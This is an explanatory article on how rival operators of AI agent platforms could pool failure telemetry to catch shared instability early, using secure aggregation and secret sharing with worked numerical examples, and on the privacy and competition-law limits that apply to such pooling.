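# Pooling telemetry across rival operators: privacy techniques and competition law

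## Rival operators, their telemetry and the secrets in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools and outside services, checks the outcome and repeats. Companies run them in large numbers to answer customers, write software, buy supplies and, increasingly, deal with other companies' agents. An *operator* is a company that runs a platform or a population of automated agents and competes with others that do the same. The term also covers network companies and firms with automated trading systems.

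Every operator collects *telemetry*, the measurements a system automatically records about its own activity, such as counts, delays and errors. Pooling telemetry means combining these measurements across operators into figures that no operator could work out alone. The main reason to do this is to detect trouble early. Agents on different platforms react to the same prices, call the same tools and often run on the same models, so trouble can build on all platforms at once while looking like ordinary noise on each. The main obstacle is that the operators are rivals. Their telemetry contains user and business information that they may not show one another, and competition law restricts even some of what they would willingly share.

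### What one operator can see

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft open standard for logging agent activity, lists the fields that a record of one agent call may contain. They include the model, identifiers for the agent and the conversation, the number of input and output tokens (word fragments) and, if the call failed, the type of error, such as a timeout. Software leaves prompt text out of the log unless somebody switches it on. An operator can therefore count failures without reading anyone's conversation, although a conversation identifier can still be traced to a person.

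Some platforms offer much less than this. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a gap analysis of the agent-hosting platform Agentverse, found no dashboards for delay, throughput or error rates, and no alerts for unexpected behaviour. Better-equipped operators face other limits. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's Claude models. They could not reliably link one agent's separate requests into a session, tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, or see agents built on other companies' models. Privacy rules also kept them from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

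Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call the resulting blind spot the "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation can see all of its own agents but not the pattern they form with everyone else's. For shared marketplaces with common rules, the study recommends instruments that aggregate data across all participants. It reports that the infrastructure for such measurements does not exist on the open internet, and that methods for aggregating across separate deployments are at an early stage. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) makes a similar point, noting that the developer owns the logs in a closed system, while nobody has a central view of an open network. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes that agents publish aggregate statistics of their interactions and keep prompts and responses private,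 but its purpose is to rank agents by competence, not to detect instability.

Rival AI companies already exchange some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A running count of failed calls fits none of these categories. The missing data are therefore continuous measurements taken the same way at several operators over the same minutes.

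### Five operators and one disturbance

Suppose five operators, A to E, each count the failed agent calls on their platforms every minute. The counts average 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50, for a total of 1,000, but they fluctuate from minute to minute. *Variance* measures this fluctuation as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a fluctuation in the original units. Each operator's count has a variance of 80, so it typically fluctuates by about 9 calls. If the five counts fluctuate independently, their variances add up, so the total has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20 calls.

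Now suppose a tool that all five operators depend on starts to fail, giving each operator 12 extra failures a minute. For any one operator, that is a rise of 1.3 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a minute at least that bad happens by chance about one time in eleven, so no operator calls an engineer. The total across all five rises by 60, or three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large in about one minute in 740, or roughly twice a day.

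An operator could eventually notice the shift alone by averaging its own count over a longer period. If successive minutes were independent, five minutes of one operator's data would give as clear a signal as one minute of the total, so the benefit of pooling in this example is faster detection. The benefit is smaller if the operators' counts already move together, because the total then fluctuates more. Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one operator. If E alone has 18 extra failures, that is two standard deviations for E and less than one for the total. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in monitoring screens that show a healthy system while particular operations fail. A pooled series can therefore only supplement each operator's own monitoring.

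*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when many institutions build agents on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), a single fault becomes a shock to all of them. Agents can also cause a disturbance through their interactions. Reid and colleagues imagine an energy market in which one seller lowers its price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the surge, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and that seller raises its price too. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading contributed to a fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US share values.

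### What a warning statistic measures

Failed calls are worth counting partly because they can cause more failed calls. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, model a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds retries up to three times. In one simulated run, the load jumped to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later because retries kept the server too busy to answer in time. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second let it recover quickly. The team also calculated that the time a full queue takes to drain rises steeply as the system's settings approach the range where it can get stuck.

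The best-known warning statistics are based on slow recovery. As a system drifts towards certain kinds of tipping point, where a small change can push it into a different state, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. One sign is rising *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between a series and itself one time step earlier. With one-minute steps, the value is near 0 when this minute's deviation doesn't help predict the next minute's, and near 1 when most of the deviation remains a minute later. Variance tends to rise too, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded and the deviations add up.

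*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the formulas for the simplest case. If disturbances decay at a rate λ (a negative number that moves towards zero as recovery slows) and random shocks have strength σ, then the autocorrelation over a delay τ is e^(λτ) and the variance is −σ²/(2λ). Suppose the pooled total of A to E has a variance of 400 and half of any disturbance normally decays within a minute, so the lag-1 (one-minute) autocorrelation is 0.5. If that time doubles to two minutes and the shocks stay equally strong, the autocorrelation rises to about 0.71 and the variance doubles to 800, though the average may still be 1,000 failures a minute.

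These signals can fail, and quite badly. The theory assumes a gradual approach, whereas the simulated retry storm began with a sudden spike, and a sudden spike may give no notice at all. Real data have been unkind even where a gradual approach seemed plausible:

- Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, followed ten honey bee colonies, five of which collapsed. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect discrimination, variance scored 0.32 or 0.53 depending on how often the team sampled the temperature, and autocorrelation 0.48 or 0.38. Plain average temperature did slightly better than either. Ten hives is a small sample, so the exact scores mean little.
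- Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index and found sixteen episodes of strongly rising variability. Nine came before a crash or a lesser crisis and seven were false alarms. Autocorrelation showed no strong rise before any of the crises.

Such results have two technical explanations that matter for pooling. Variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a safe system because the outside noise has changed, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that monitoring the wrong variable may reveal nothing until the system is very close to a tipping point. Whether failed calls are the right variable for agent populations is an open question. In August 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques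 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reported that little data existed on real-world failures of agent systems. Without a record of failures, it is hard to check whether warnings are accurate. For now, a rise in these statistics is a reason for engineers to investigate but a weak basis for automatic shutdowns.

### Three kinds of secret

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Those fears stem from three kinds of secret, which people often call "confidential" without distinguishing between them. The law protects a different party in each case, which determines who can agree to a disclosure.

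The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects users' *personal data*, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An operator cannot waive this protection on its users' behalf and needs a lawful ground, such as consent, to pass the data on.

*Trade secret* law protects the firm. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both of 2016, set similar conditions: the information is not generally known, it has value because of that, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The firm may choose to disclose the secret, but it can also lose protection by accident. If an operator sends figures to rivals without confidentiality terms or technical safeguards, a court may no longer consider its steps reasonable.

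*Competitively sensitive information* is information, such as prices, costs, output or plans, that could help rivals coordinate instead of compete. Competition law restricts sharing it to protect customers and the market, so two rivals can break the law by swapping production plans even if both consent.

The same item can fall under more than one heading, as three examples show.

| Item | Personal data? | Trade secret? | Competitively sensitive? |
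|---|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt | Yes, if someone could link it to a person through its content or an account identifier | Sometimes, but the secret usually belongs to the user or the user's employer | Seldom |
| A model's error rate | No, once it averages over many users | Yes, if the operator guards it and gains from doing so; no, if the operator publishes it | Possibly, if it is recent and helps rivals judge quality or cost |
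| Total daily traffic | No | Possibly, on the same conditions | Usually, because it is close to a measure of output and, next to rivals' totals, of market share |

Stripping names from the logs deals with only the first of the three columns. Picking a statistic that sounds harmless doesn't help much either, because rivals may be able to use it to estimate an operator's output. If they know that about 1% of agent calls fail across the industry, they can infer from A's 400 failures a minute that A handles about 40,000 calls a minute, or 58 million a day. Contracts can also require confidentiality, which Reid and colleagues list with customer consent and commercial sensitivity among the obligations that can get lost when data move from one organisation to another.

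### Input privacy, output privacy and the parties to guard against

Firms that worry about disclosure often share only coarse summaries. According to the foreword to a United Nations guide on privacy technologies (2023), some telephone companies gave governments only highly aggregated location data during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was too coarse for detailed analysis. Privacy technologies are meant to allow more detailed analysis while protecting the data, and they offer two separate guarantees.

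*Input privacy* means that nobody learns an operator's data from taking part in the computation. The Open University's teaching material *PETs for Input Privacy* names a trusted third party as one way to achieve it. Another is cryptography that splits each number into pieces that are meaningless on their own. *Output privacy* means that the published result does not reveal protected data. Input privacy does not guarantee output privacy. Input privacy technologies compute the exact output that the parties defined in advance, as Ricciato (2023) of the EU's statistical office Eurostat explains, and an exact output can reveal a great deal.

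If only operators A and B pool their counts, each can work out the other's count from the total. Flawless cryptography can hide the individual counts while they are added, but if the total is 700, A can subtract its own 400 and learn that B had 300. The calculation protects input privacy but not output privacy, and better cryptography would not help because the total itself reveals B's count to A.

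The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Suppose all five operators send their full logs, including prompts, to a contractor that publishes one word an hour, either "normal" or "elevated". Readers learn almost nothing about any operator, but the contractor can read all the logs, and so can anyone who breaks into its servers. The output has to reveal something about the inputs or it could not warn anyone, so the practical question is how much it reveals and about whom.

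A privacy guarantee must also specify the kind of adversary it protects against. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. For example, operator C submits its true count of 150, but keeps every message it receives and has an analyst study them. A *malicious* party may also break the protocol, for instance by sending malformed messages or dropping out when doing so would expose someone else's number. Parties of either kind may collude. If A, C, D and E share their counts after the five-way total comes out, they can recover B's count by subtraction. The semi-honest assumption is a sensible starting point for a pool of operators, because named companies under contract have more reason to follow a protocol than anonymous strangers do, but can still be expected to be curious about their rivals' data.

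Protection against malicious parties usually requires extra computation and communication, and it does not stop a party from entering a false number. If C enters 120 when the true count is 150, every message it sends can still be valid, and the protocol will correctly compute a sum that includes the false count.

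## Adding up secret numbers: secure aggregation

To follow the pooled series, the operators need only the total of their counts each minute. In the 1980s, cryptographers developed *secure multiparty computation*, which lets several parties compute in principle any joint result while keeping their inputs secret. The general methods can be slow, but a sum is about the easiest case. *Secure aggregation* is the branch that deals with sums, and its simplest version needs only random numbers, addition and subtraction.

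### Masks that cancel

Suppose operators A, B and C have 400, 300 and 150 failed calls in a given minute. They do all their arithmetic modulo 10,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 10,000. A four-digit counter does the same when it rolls over from 9,999 to 0.

1. Each pair of operators privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 9,999, called a mask. Say A and B draw 7,120, A and C draw 2,045, and B and C draw 9,310.
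2. In each pair, the operator earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. A gets 400 + 7,120 + 2,045 = 9,565. B gets 300 − 7,120 + 9,310 = 2,490. C gets 150 − 2,045 − 9,310 = −11,205, which is 8,795 modulo 10,000.
3. All three publish their results, and anyone can add them up. The sum is 20,850, or 850 modulo 10,000. Each mask went in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the true total remains.

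Suppose an outsider sees A's 9,565 and wonders whether A had 400 failures or 4,000. For 400, A's two masks must add up to 9,165, and for 4,000 they must add up to 5,565. Because the operators drew the masks at random, both sums are equally likely. The same is true for all 10,000 possible counts, so the outsider can't use the message to narrow them down, even with unlimited computing power.

C knows more than an outsider because it holds two of the masks. It can remove them from the other operators' messages, which leaves 7,520 for A and 3,180 for B. Both numbers still contain the mask that A and B share, so C learns nothing from either one alone. Added together they give 700, but C could already get that by subtracting its own 150 from the published total. With all five operators in the pool, even C, D and E together would learn only the combined count of A and B.

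For the scheme to work, the modulus must be larger than any total that could occur, even in a disaster. With a modulus of 10,000, a retry storm that pushed the total to 10,850 would appear as 850, which would look like an ordinary minute. Ricciato and Burkhart (2011), in *Reduce to the Max*, a proposal for rival internet providers to combine traffic measurements, point out that 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is a convenient choice because computer hardware already wraps around at that value. The operators also need fresh masks every minute. If A used the same masks twice and sent 9,577 the second time, everyone could see that its failures had risen by 12.

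### A proposal for banks

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed using this arithmetic to measure risk across the financial system. Before 2010, it notes, even firms as important as AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to tell any regulator their leverage or their exposure to trading partners. Banks guard such figures closely because they have few patents and protect their methods mainly through trade secrecy. A total across all banks could have given a warning without exposing any single bank.

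In the Secure-Sum protocol, each bank sends a separate random number to every other bank. It then adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result. Abbe and his co-authors, who designed the protocol, proved that everything a bank sees depends only on its own figure and the total.

They demonstrated the protocol on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, using quarterly figures from June 1986 to December 2010. They worked in billions of dollars modulo 30,000, which left room for up to $10 trillion per bank. On a chart, the numbers that the banks would have exchanged and published look random, but the published ones add up to the correct total every quarter. The loan figures were already public, so the demonstration tested the arithmetic on realistic data but not whether banks would agree to take part. The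 secrecy proof also assumes that nobody cheats or colludes, which is a strong assumption in a pool of three because any two banks that share their figures can work out the third's.

### Splitting a number into shares

With masks, if one participant fails to answer, the others get no total. *Secret sharing* can tolerate some missing participants because it splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. The standard version, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

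To share its count, A draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 400. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are the shares. A keeps the first and sends the second to B and the third to C. The arithmetic is again modular, but the modulus is now 10,007 because the method needs a prime number. If A's line rises by 6,000 per step, the shares are 6,400, 2,393 (12,400 minus 10,007) and 8,393 (18,400 minus 10,007). B and C do the same with their own counts, using lines that rise by 5,000 and 2,000 per step.

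| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 400 | 6,400 | 2,393 | 8,393 |
| B's count, 300 | 5,300 | 293 | 5,293 |
| C's count, 150 | 2,150 | 4,150 | 6,150 |
| Column sum, modulo 10,007 | 3,843 | 6,836 | 9,829 |

Each operator then adds up its own column and publishes the sum. Adding the three lines gives another line, which crosses the axis at 400 + 300 + 150 = 850. The column sums rise by 2,993 per step, so one step back from the first sum, 3,843, is 850. Any two column sums are enough to find this line, so if one operator drops out after the shares have been sent, the other two can still finish.

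That tolerance also lets any two operators recover every individual count by comparing their columns. The number of shares needed to recover a secret is the *threshold*, which designers can set by choosing the type of curve. A parabola takes three points to determine, a cubic curve takes four, and so on. A higher threshold protects against larger coalitions but allows fewer participants to fail.

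Addition requires no communication, because each operator adds the shares it already holds. Multiplication is harder. To get the product of A's count and B's count, each operator could multiply its two shares, but the product of two lines is a parabola, which two points can't determine. Another multiplication would raise the degree again. The parabola also isn't random, because it is always the product of two lines, and that pattern could leak information. So the operators need another round of communication after each multiplication. Each operator splits its product into new shares, sends one to each of the others, and combines the shares it receives into its share of a fresh random line. Ricciato and Burkhart put the traffic at n² messages for n participants, or 25 for five operators.

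Abbe and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed protocols for correlations between two institutions, which require multiplying one institution's figures by the other's. Those protocols take three rounds, while a sum takes two. An operator can still square its own count before sharing it, because that involves no other operator's secret. General-purpose systems such as SEPIA, which Burkhart helped build for network measurements, can also multiply secrets, but doing so takes additional rounds.

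### When a participant goes silent

If C crashes after agreeing on the masks but before publishing anything, the messages from A and B add up to 2,055. This number is meaningless because it still includes the masks they share with C. A and B could recover their correct total by revealing those two masks, 2,045 and 9,310. Subtracting both gives 700.

But C may only have been slow. If its message, 8,795, arrives a second later, anyone who has seen the two masks can add them back and read C's count of 150. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that ordinary delay could cause this. A dishonest collector could also cause it by pretending that C's message never came.

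The group, most of whose members worked at Google, published a full solution a year later. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, wanted to combine data from mobile phones, which lose their connections all the time. A central server passes on the messages and computes the sum, and the protocol combines masks with secret sharing:

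1. Every participant publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key. From its own private key and another participant's public key, each member of a pair can compute the same secret seed, which software expands into as many masks as the pair needs.
2. Every participant splits its private key into Shamir shares and gives one to each of the others. It also draws a seed for a second, personal mask that it shares with nobody, and splits that seed in the same way.
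3. Every participant sends the server its number with both the pairwise masks and the personal mask added.
4. The server announces who answered. For a participant that answered, the others send their shares of its personal seed. For one that went silent, they send their shares of its private key, from which the server reconstructs the missing pairwise masks. An honest participant never sends both kinds of share for the same person.

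Suppose C's personal mask is 3,333. Its late message is then 2,128 instead of 8,795. The server can remove the pairwise masks to get 3,483, but it can't separate the 150 from the personal mask. Because the masks now come from seeds, secrecy depends on nobody being able to break the key exchange, which is a weaker guarantee than truly random masks provide.

A dishonest server could also tell D that C went silent and tell E that C answered, to try to collect both kinds of share. The stronger version of the protocol guards against this by making participants sign the list of those who answered. They release shares only if at least *t* of them signed the same list, where *t* is the threshold. An honest participant signs only one list, but one colluding with the server may sign two, so if *c* of the *n* participants collude, the server can gather at most *n* + *c* signatures. Two conflicting lists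 need 2*t* signatures, so the protocol is safe when 2*t* is greater than *n* + *c*.

With five operators, a threshold of three lets two go silent but gives no protection if even one operator colludes with a dishonest server. A threshold of four protects against two colluding operators but lets only one go silent.

If the server is only semi-honest, the threshold just has to exceed the number of colluders. Even then, secure aggregation is possible only if the participants that remain outnumber the potential colluders, as *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026) proves for networks with relays between the participants and the server. Otherwise the colluders could do the unmasking by themselves. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the matching limit for a single server, where at most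 *N* − *T* − 1 of *N* participants can drop out if *T* collude. With five operators and two colluders, at most two operators can drop out.

### Two or more servers

A second server makes most of this machinery unnecessary. Suppose A draws a random number, 6,180, and sends it to server X. It sends server Y its count minus that number, 400 − 6,180, which is 4,220 modulo 10,000. Either number alone is random. B sends 1,955 to X and 8,345 to Y, and C sends 7,301 and 2,849. Each server adds up the numbers it received, modulo 10,000, and publishes the result. X publishes 5,436 and Y publishes 5,414, which add up to 850 modulo 10,000, the combined count.

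The operators never have to contact one another. If C sends nothing, the servers leave it out and publish the total for A and B. They just have to agree on whom to include, in case C's message reached only one of them. Two-server designs can do more than add up a single column. *The Mastic VDAF* (Davis, Mouris and colleagues, 2024), an expired draft for an internet standard, describes one that totals the contributions in a chosen category without revealing which participants belong to it.

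The counts stay secret only if X and Y don't combine their data, because together they can read every count. Each can also spoil the result by publishing a wrong sum. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a way to detect tampering, using three servers with overlapping shares. The servers compute the result and compare digital fingerprints of it, so a change by one server alone produces a mismatch.

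According to *Distributed HDMM* (2025), multi-server protocols are highly efficient, but a company that collects data usually has trouble finding another organisation that verifiably does not collude with it. A pool of rivals is better placed, since its members already distrust one another and could each insist on a host they trust. The choice of hosts would still matter a great deal, because if A and B ran the two servers, they would have the means and a motive to look at the counts of three smaller competitors.

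An operator can't always waive its own protection. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (2026) shows that a design sometimes has to protect a participant that didn't ask for secrecy, because its number and the total would together reveal another participant's number.

### Protocols for millions of phones

Most research on secure aggregation is about phones, which present nearly every difficulty. They drop out unpredictably, cannot contact one another directly and have no built-in way to check whom they are communicating with. Each may also send a list of a million numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues tested their 2017 protocol with 500 simulated participants, each holding 100,000 numbers. The server needed 2 seconds of computing when everyone responded, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. The time increased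 because the server had to regenerate the masks of every missing participant.

In that protocol, each phone's work grows with the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* slowed this growth sharply. Later designs tried to let each phone send one message and then disconnect. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) achieved this with a small committee that helps the server decrypt the total. The committee must stay available instead, and *DisAgg* (2026) counts two rounds to set it up and two more to decrypt. In *OPA* (2024), committee members also send only one message per total, and the protocol can check that inputs are valid.

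*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026), presented at a computer security conference in November 2026, describes one of the newest designs. In earlier single-server protocols, the server had to forward encrypted shares from the participants to the helpers who later assist with unmasking. The new design removes that step. A participant and a helper use a common key to generate the same random-looking number. The participant subtracts this number from the helper's share and sends the server the difference. The helper can generate the number when the server requests it, so it doesn't need to receive anything beforehand.

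In this design, adding the keys gives the key to the sum of the masks, apart from a small rounding error that the encoding removes. The server therefore learns only the sum of the keys. With 100 participants, Zhou reports nearly 100 times less communication for the helpers than in earlier methods, and about 17% less computation. Computing time for participants fell by 51% to 75% on lists of about 262,000 numbers.

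These savings come with weaker security. Zhou's protocol assumes that everyone is semi-honest and that fewer helpers than the threshold collude with the server. With five helpers and a threshold of three, two can collude and two can go silent. The version of OPA that withstands malicious parties requires that fewer than a third of the helpers be silent or corrupt, which means at most one of five. The secrecy of both designs also depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

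At the largest scale, the bottleneck is checking that the server added correctly. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this check to a proof of less than 60 kilobytes for 8 million participants, which a committee member can verify in under a second. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google is combining a new secure aggregation protocol with secure hardware to measure how well features on Android phones work.

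Researchers keep finding holes in published protocols:

- Hafezi and colleagues found a gap in Willow's security proof. The proof did not rule out attacks in which a dishonest participant builds its encrypted contribution out of somebody else's. They closed it by requiring a stronger kind of cryptographic proof from participants.
- An earlier protocol, ACORN-robust, lets the server identify misbehaving participants and remove them. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that a malicious server could falsely accuse an honest participant and so obtain what it needs to unmask that participant's data. The false report of a dropout worked the same way.
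- A single server that turns malicious can announce any total it likes. *Distributed HDMM* accepts this limitation, since the inputs remain secret even then.
- Some entries in a long list may have only one contributor, whose number the "sum" then reveals. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) releases an entry only if enough honest participants contributed to it. A pool that broke failures down by tool would need a similar rule.

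### What five companies need

Five companies with data centres and legal teams face few of the problems that phones do. They can exchange keys when they sign the contract, which rules out an attack that Bonawitz and colleagues worry about, in which the server impersonates all of a phone's partners and collects every share of its secrets. Each operator can also send its masked counts to all the others, as the banks do in the Secure-Sum protocol. Each then adds up the total itself, so no server can falsify it. The operator that sends last still has a small unfair advantage, because it can compute the total before the others and then refuse to send its own counts.

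*FederBoost* (2020), a system that lets organisations train a model together, leaves out the recovery steps on the assumption that large organisations will not drop out midway. Ricciato and Burkhart save time by preparing the masks in advance. Each participant sends random numbers to several others and subtracts the sum of those numbers from its own mask, so that all the masks together add up to zero. Sending to *l* + 1 others protects against *l* colluders. In a pool of five, each operator can send to at most four others, which protects against three colluders. The operators could prepare a day's 1,440 masks, one for each minute, overnight. Each would then send a single short message per minute, as it would with no protection.

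The weak point is again a participant that drops out without warning. One that leaves in an orderly way can hand its unused masks to another, but a crash makes the whole stock of masks useless. The usual remedy is to start again without the missing member. *A Management Framework for Secure Multiparty Computation in Dynamic Environments* (von Maltitz, Smarzly and colleagues, 2018) describes software that removes failed machines and restarts the computation. In tests on a local network, a secure sum based on secret sharing took 1,006 milliseconds among three machines and 1,012 among eleven. Almost all of that time was a fixed one-second wait in the software used for the sums. Even with several restarts, a total would be ready well within the minute.

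Full dropout recovery also requires little data transfer. Five operators adding up one number would each transfer about one kilobyte per round, or 1.4 megabytes a day, by Bonawitz and colleagues' formula. Recovery may be worth having in a telemetry pool, because an operator having an outage is the most likely to drop out, and that is when the others most need the total. Recovery does not restore the missing count, though. If A drops out, the total falls from about 1,000 to about 600, which looks like a sudden improvement. The pool therefore has to publish the list of operators that answered with every total. It also has to avoid publishing totals both with and without A for the same minute, since the difference is A's count.

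## Warning statistics that can be computed from totals

Secure aggregation gives the operators the pooled series one total at a time. *Privacy-preserving aggregation of time-series data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) presents a scheme for computing such repeated sums. The operators can calculate some warning statistics from these totals with ordinary arithmetic, but others require a second sum or slower cryptographic methods that multiply secret values.

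### What the pooled series gives directly

Anyone with the latest 30 totals can calculate the variance over the past half hour. For the lag-1 autocorrelation, they multiply each minute's deviation from the mean by the previous minute's, average the products and divide by the variance. Neither calculation discloses anything that the totals don't already disclose. The operators can therefore try out new statistics on old totals without any more cryptography.

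Estimating these statistics reliably requires enough minutes of data. If successive totals are independent and the true variance is 400, an estimate from 30 totals is typically off by about 105, so a tripling of the variance would be easy to detect. A change in autocorrelation is harder to detect. In the running example, autocorrelation rises by only 0.21 when disturbances take twice as long to fade, and the typical error over 30 minutes is about 0.16. The operators would need roughly two and a half hours of totals before the rise was three times the typical error, and a fast-moving failure could be over by then.

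### How a total reveals common movement

The variance of a total depends partly on whether the operators' counts move together. Take just A and B, and let *a* and *b* be the distances of their counts from their averages in a given minute. Their total is then *a* + *b* away from its own average, and squaring gives

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

Averaged over many minutes, *a*² becomes A's variance and *b*² becomes B's. The average of *ab* is their *covariance*, which is positive if the two counts tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. With five operators, squaring produces five squares and two copies of the product for each of the ten pairs:

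variance of the total = sum of the 5 variances + 2 × sum of the 10 covariances.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. In the running example, every pairwise correlation is normally 0, so the total has a variance of 5 × 80 = 400. If all five operators come to depend on the same overloaded tool and every pairwise correlation rises to 0.5, each covariance becomes 0.5 × 80 = 40. The ten pairs then add 2 × 10 × 40 = 800 to the variance of the total, which triples to 1,200. Each operator's own count still has a variance of 80, so no operator could detect the change from its own data.

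A variance of 1,200 could also arise if each operator's variance has tripled to 240 and the counts are still independent. A second secure sum distinguishes the two cases. Every half hour, each operator calculates the variance of its own 30 counts and submits it to the same protocol. If the second sum is 400, the other 800 must come from the covariances. If it is 1,200, the covariances add up to zero. The operators must use the same 30 minutes and the same formula. They must also multiply their variances by, say, 100 before rounding them, because the masks work on whole numbers.

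Autocorrelation can be split up in the same way. Suppose each operator's own lag-1 autocorrelation is only 0.2, but a rise at one operator tends to spread to the others, giving a covariance of 20 between each operator's value and every other operator's value a minute later. If the ordinary correlations are 0.5 as before, the pooled series has an autocorrelation of 0.4, twice that of any single operator. A third sum, of the operators' own lagged products, would show how much of the pooled autocorrelation comes from the spread.

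### When a total hides the trouble

Pooling dilutes the signal of slower recovery at a single operator, just as it dilutes a few extra failures there. Suppose disturbances at A begin to take twice as long to fade, while the other four operators do not change and all five counts are independent. A's variance doubles to 160 and its autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.71, but the pooled variance rises only from 400 to 480 and the pooled autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.57. Both pooled changes are smaller than the typical error in estimates from half an hour of data.

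Opposite movements can cancel completely in the pooled total. If a large group of agents keeps switching between A and B, failures at A may rise by exactly as much as failures at B fall. Each operator's variance then jumps from 80 to 800, but their combined count stays constant. The pooled variance drops to 240, which is the contribution of C, D and E, and the system looks calmer than usual. The second sum, which adds the five operators' variances, helps again here. It comes to 1,840, so the covariances must contribute −1,600, and such a large negative contribution is itself a warning.

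Even two sums can fail to show a change. If the correlation between A and B rises to 0.5 while that between C and D falls to −0.5, the covariances still add up to zero. Only the correlations of individual pairs would show the change, and computing them requires secure multiplication.

A simpler safeguard is to count the operators that report a problem, as well as adding up their failures. In conditional counting, as Ricciato and Burkhart call it, each participant submits 1 if it meets an agreed condition and 0 otherwise. For example, the condition could be at least 12 failures above the operator's own average, with the pool raising an alarm when three or more operators meet it. A single badly affected operator can't trigger this alarm. If a faulty tool gives every operator 12 extra failures, the rule catches about half of the affected minutes, as does an alarm set at 60 failures above the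 average total. But it gives a false alarm in about one normal minute in 160, compared with one in 740 for the alarm on the total.

### Beyond a single sum

Participants can compute many more statistics from sums if they are willing to publish intermediate results. Ricciato and Burkhart build histograms by adding one counter per category. They find the largest value by repeated counting. They first count how many participants have values above 512, then how many have values above 256 or 768, depending on the first count, and so on. For values below 1,024, this takes ten steps. Everyone sees the result of every step and so learns more about the distribution than the maximum. The participants have to decide whether each intermediate result is safe to publish.

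Multiplication on secret shares lets the operators publish only the final result of a calculation. Entropy, for example, is useful for monitoring because it measures how evenly something is spread. One version takes each tool's fraction of all failures, squares the fractions, adds up the squares and subtracts the sum from 1. If ten tools each cause 100 of 1,000 failures, the entropy is 0.9. If one tool causes 550 and the other nine cause 50 each, it falls to 0.675, even though the total hasn't changed. The operators would have to publish the number of failures for every tool if they could only compute sums. With multiplication, they can square each tool's total while it is still secret and publish only the sum of the squares and the overall total.

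Another example is the number of different tools that are failing anywhere. For each tool, each operator enters 0 if it has seen the tool fail and 1 if it hasn't. The product of the five entries is 1 only if no operator has seen a failure. Adding up these products gives the number of healthy tools, and subtracting that from the total number of tools gives the number failing somewhere, without revealing which ones they are.

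| Statistic | What each operator enters | Secret operations | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and autocorrelation of the pooled series | Its count each minute | One sum a minute | Each minute's total |
| Total covariance | Its counts and its own variance | One further sum per window | The totals and the sum of variances |
| Number of operators in trouble | 1 or 0 | One sum | That number |
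| Failures by tool | One count per tool | One sum per tool | Every tool's total |
| Largest count | 1 or 0 at each step | Repeated sums | The answer at every step |
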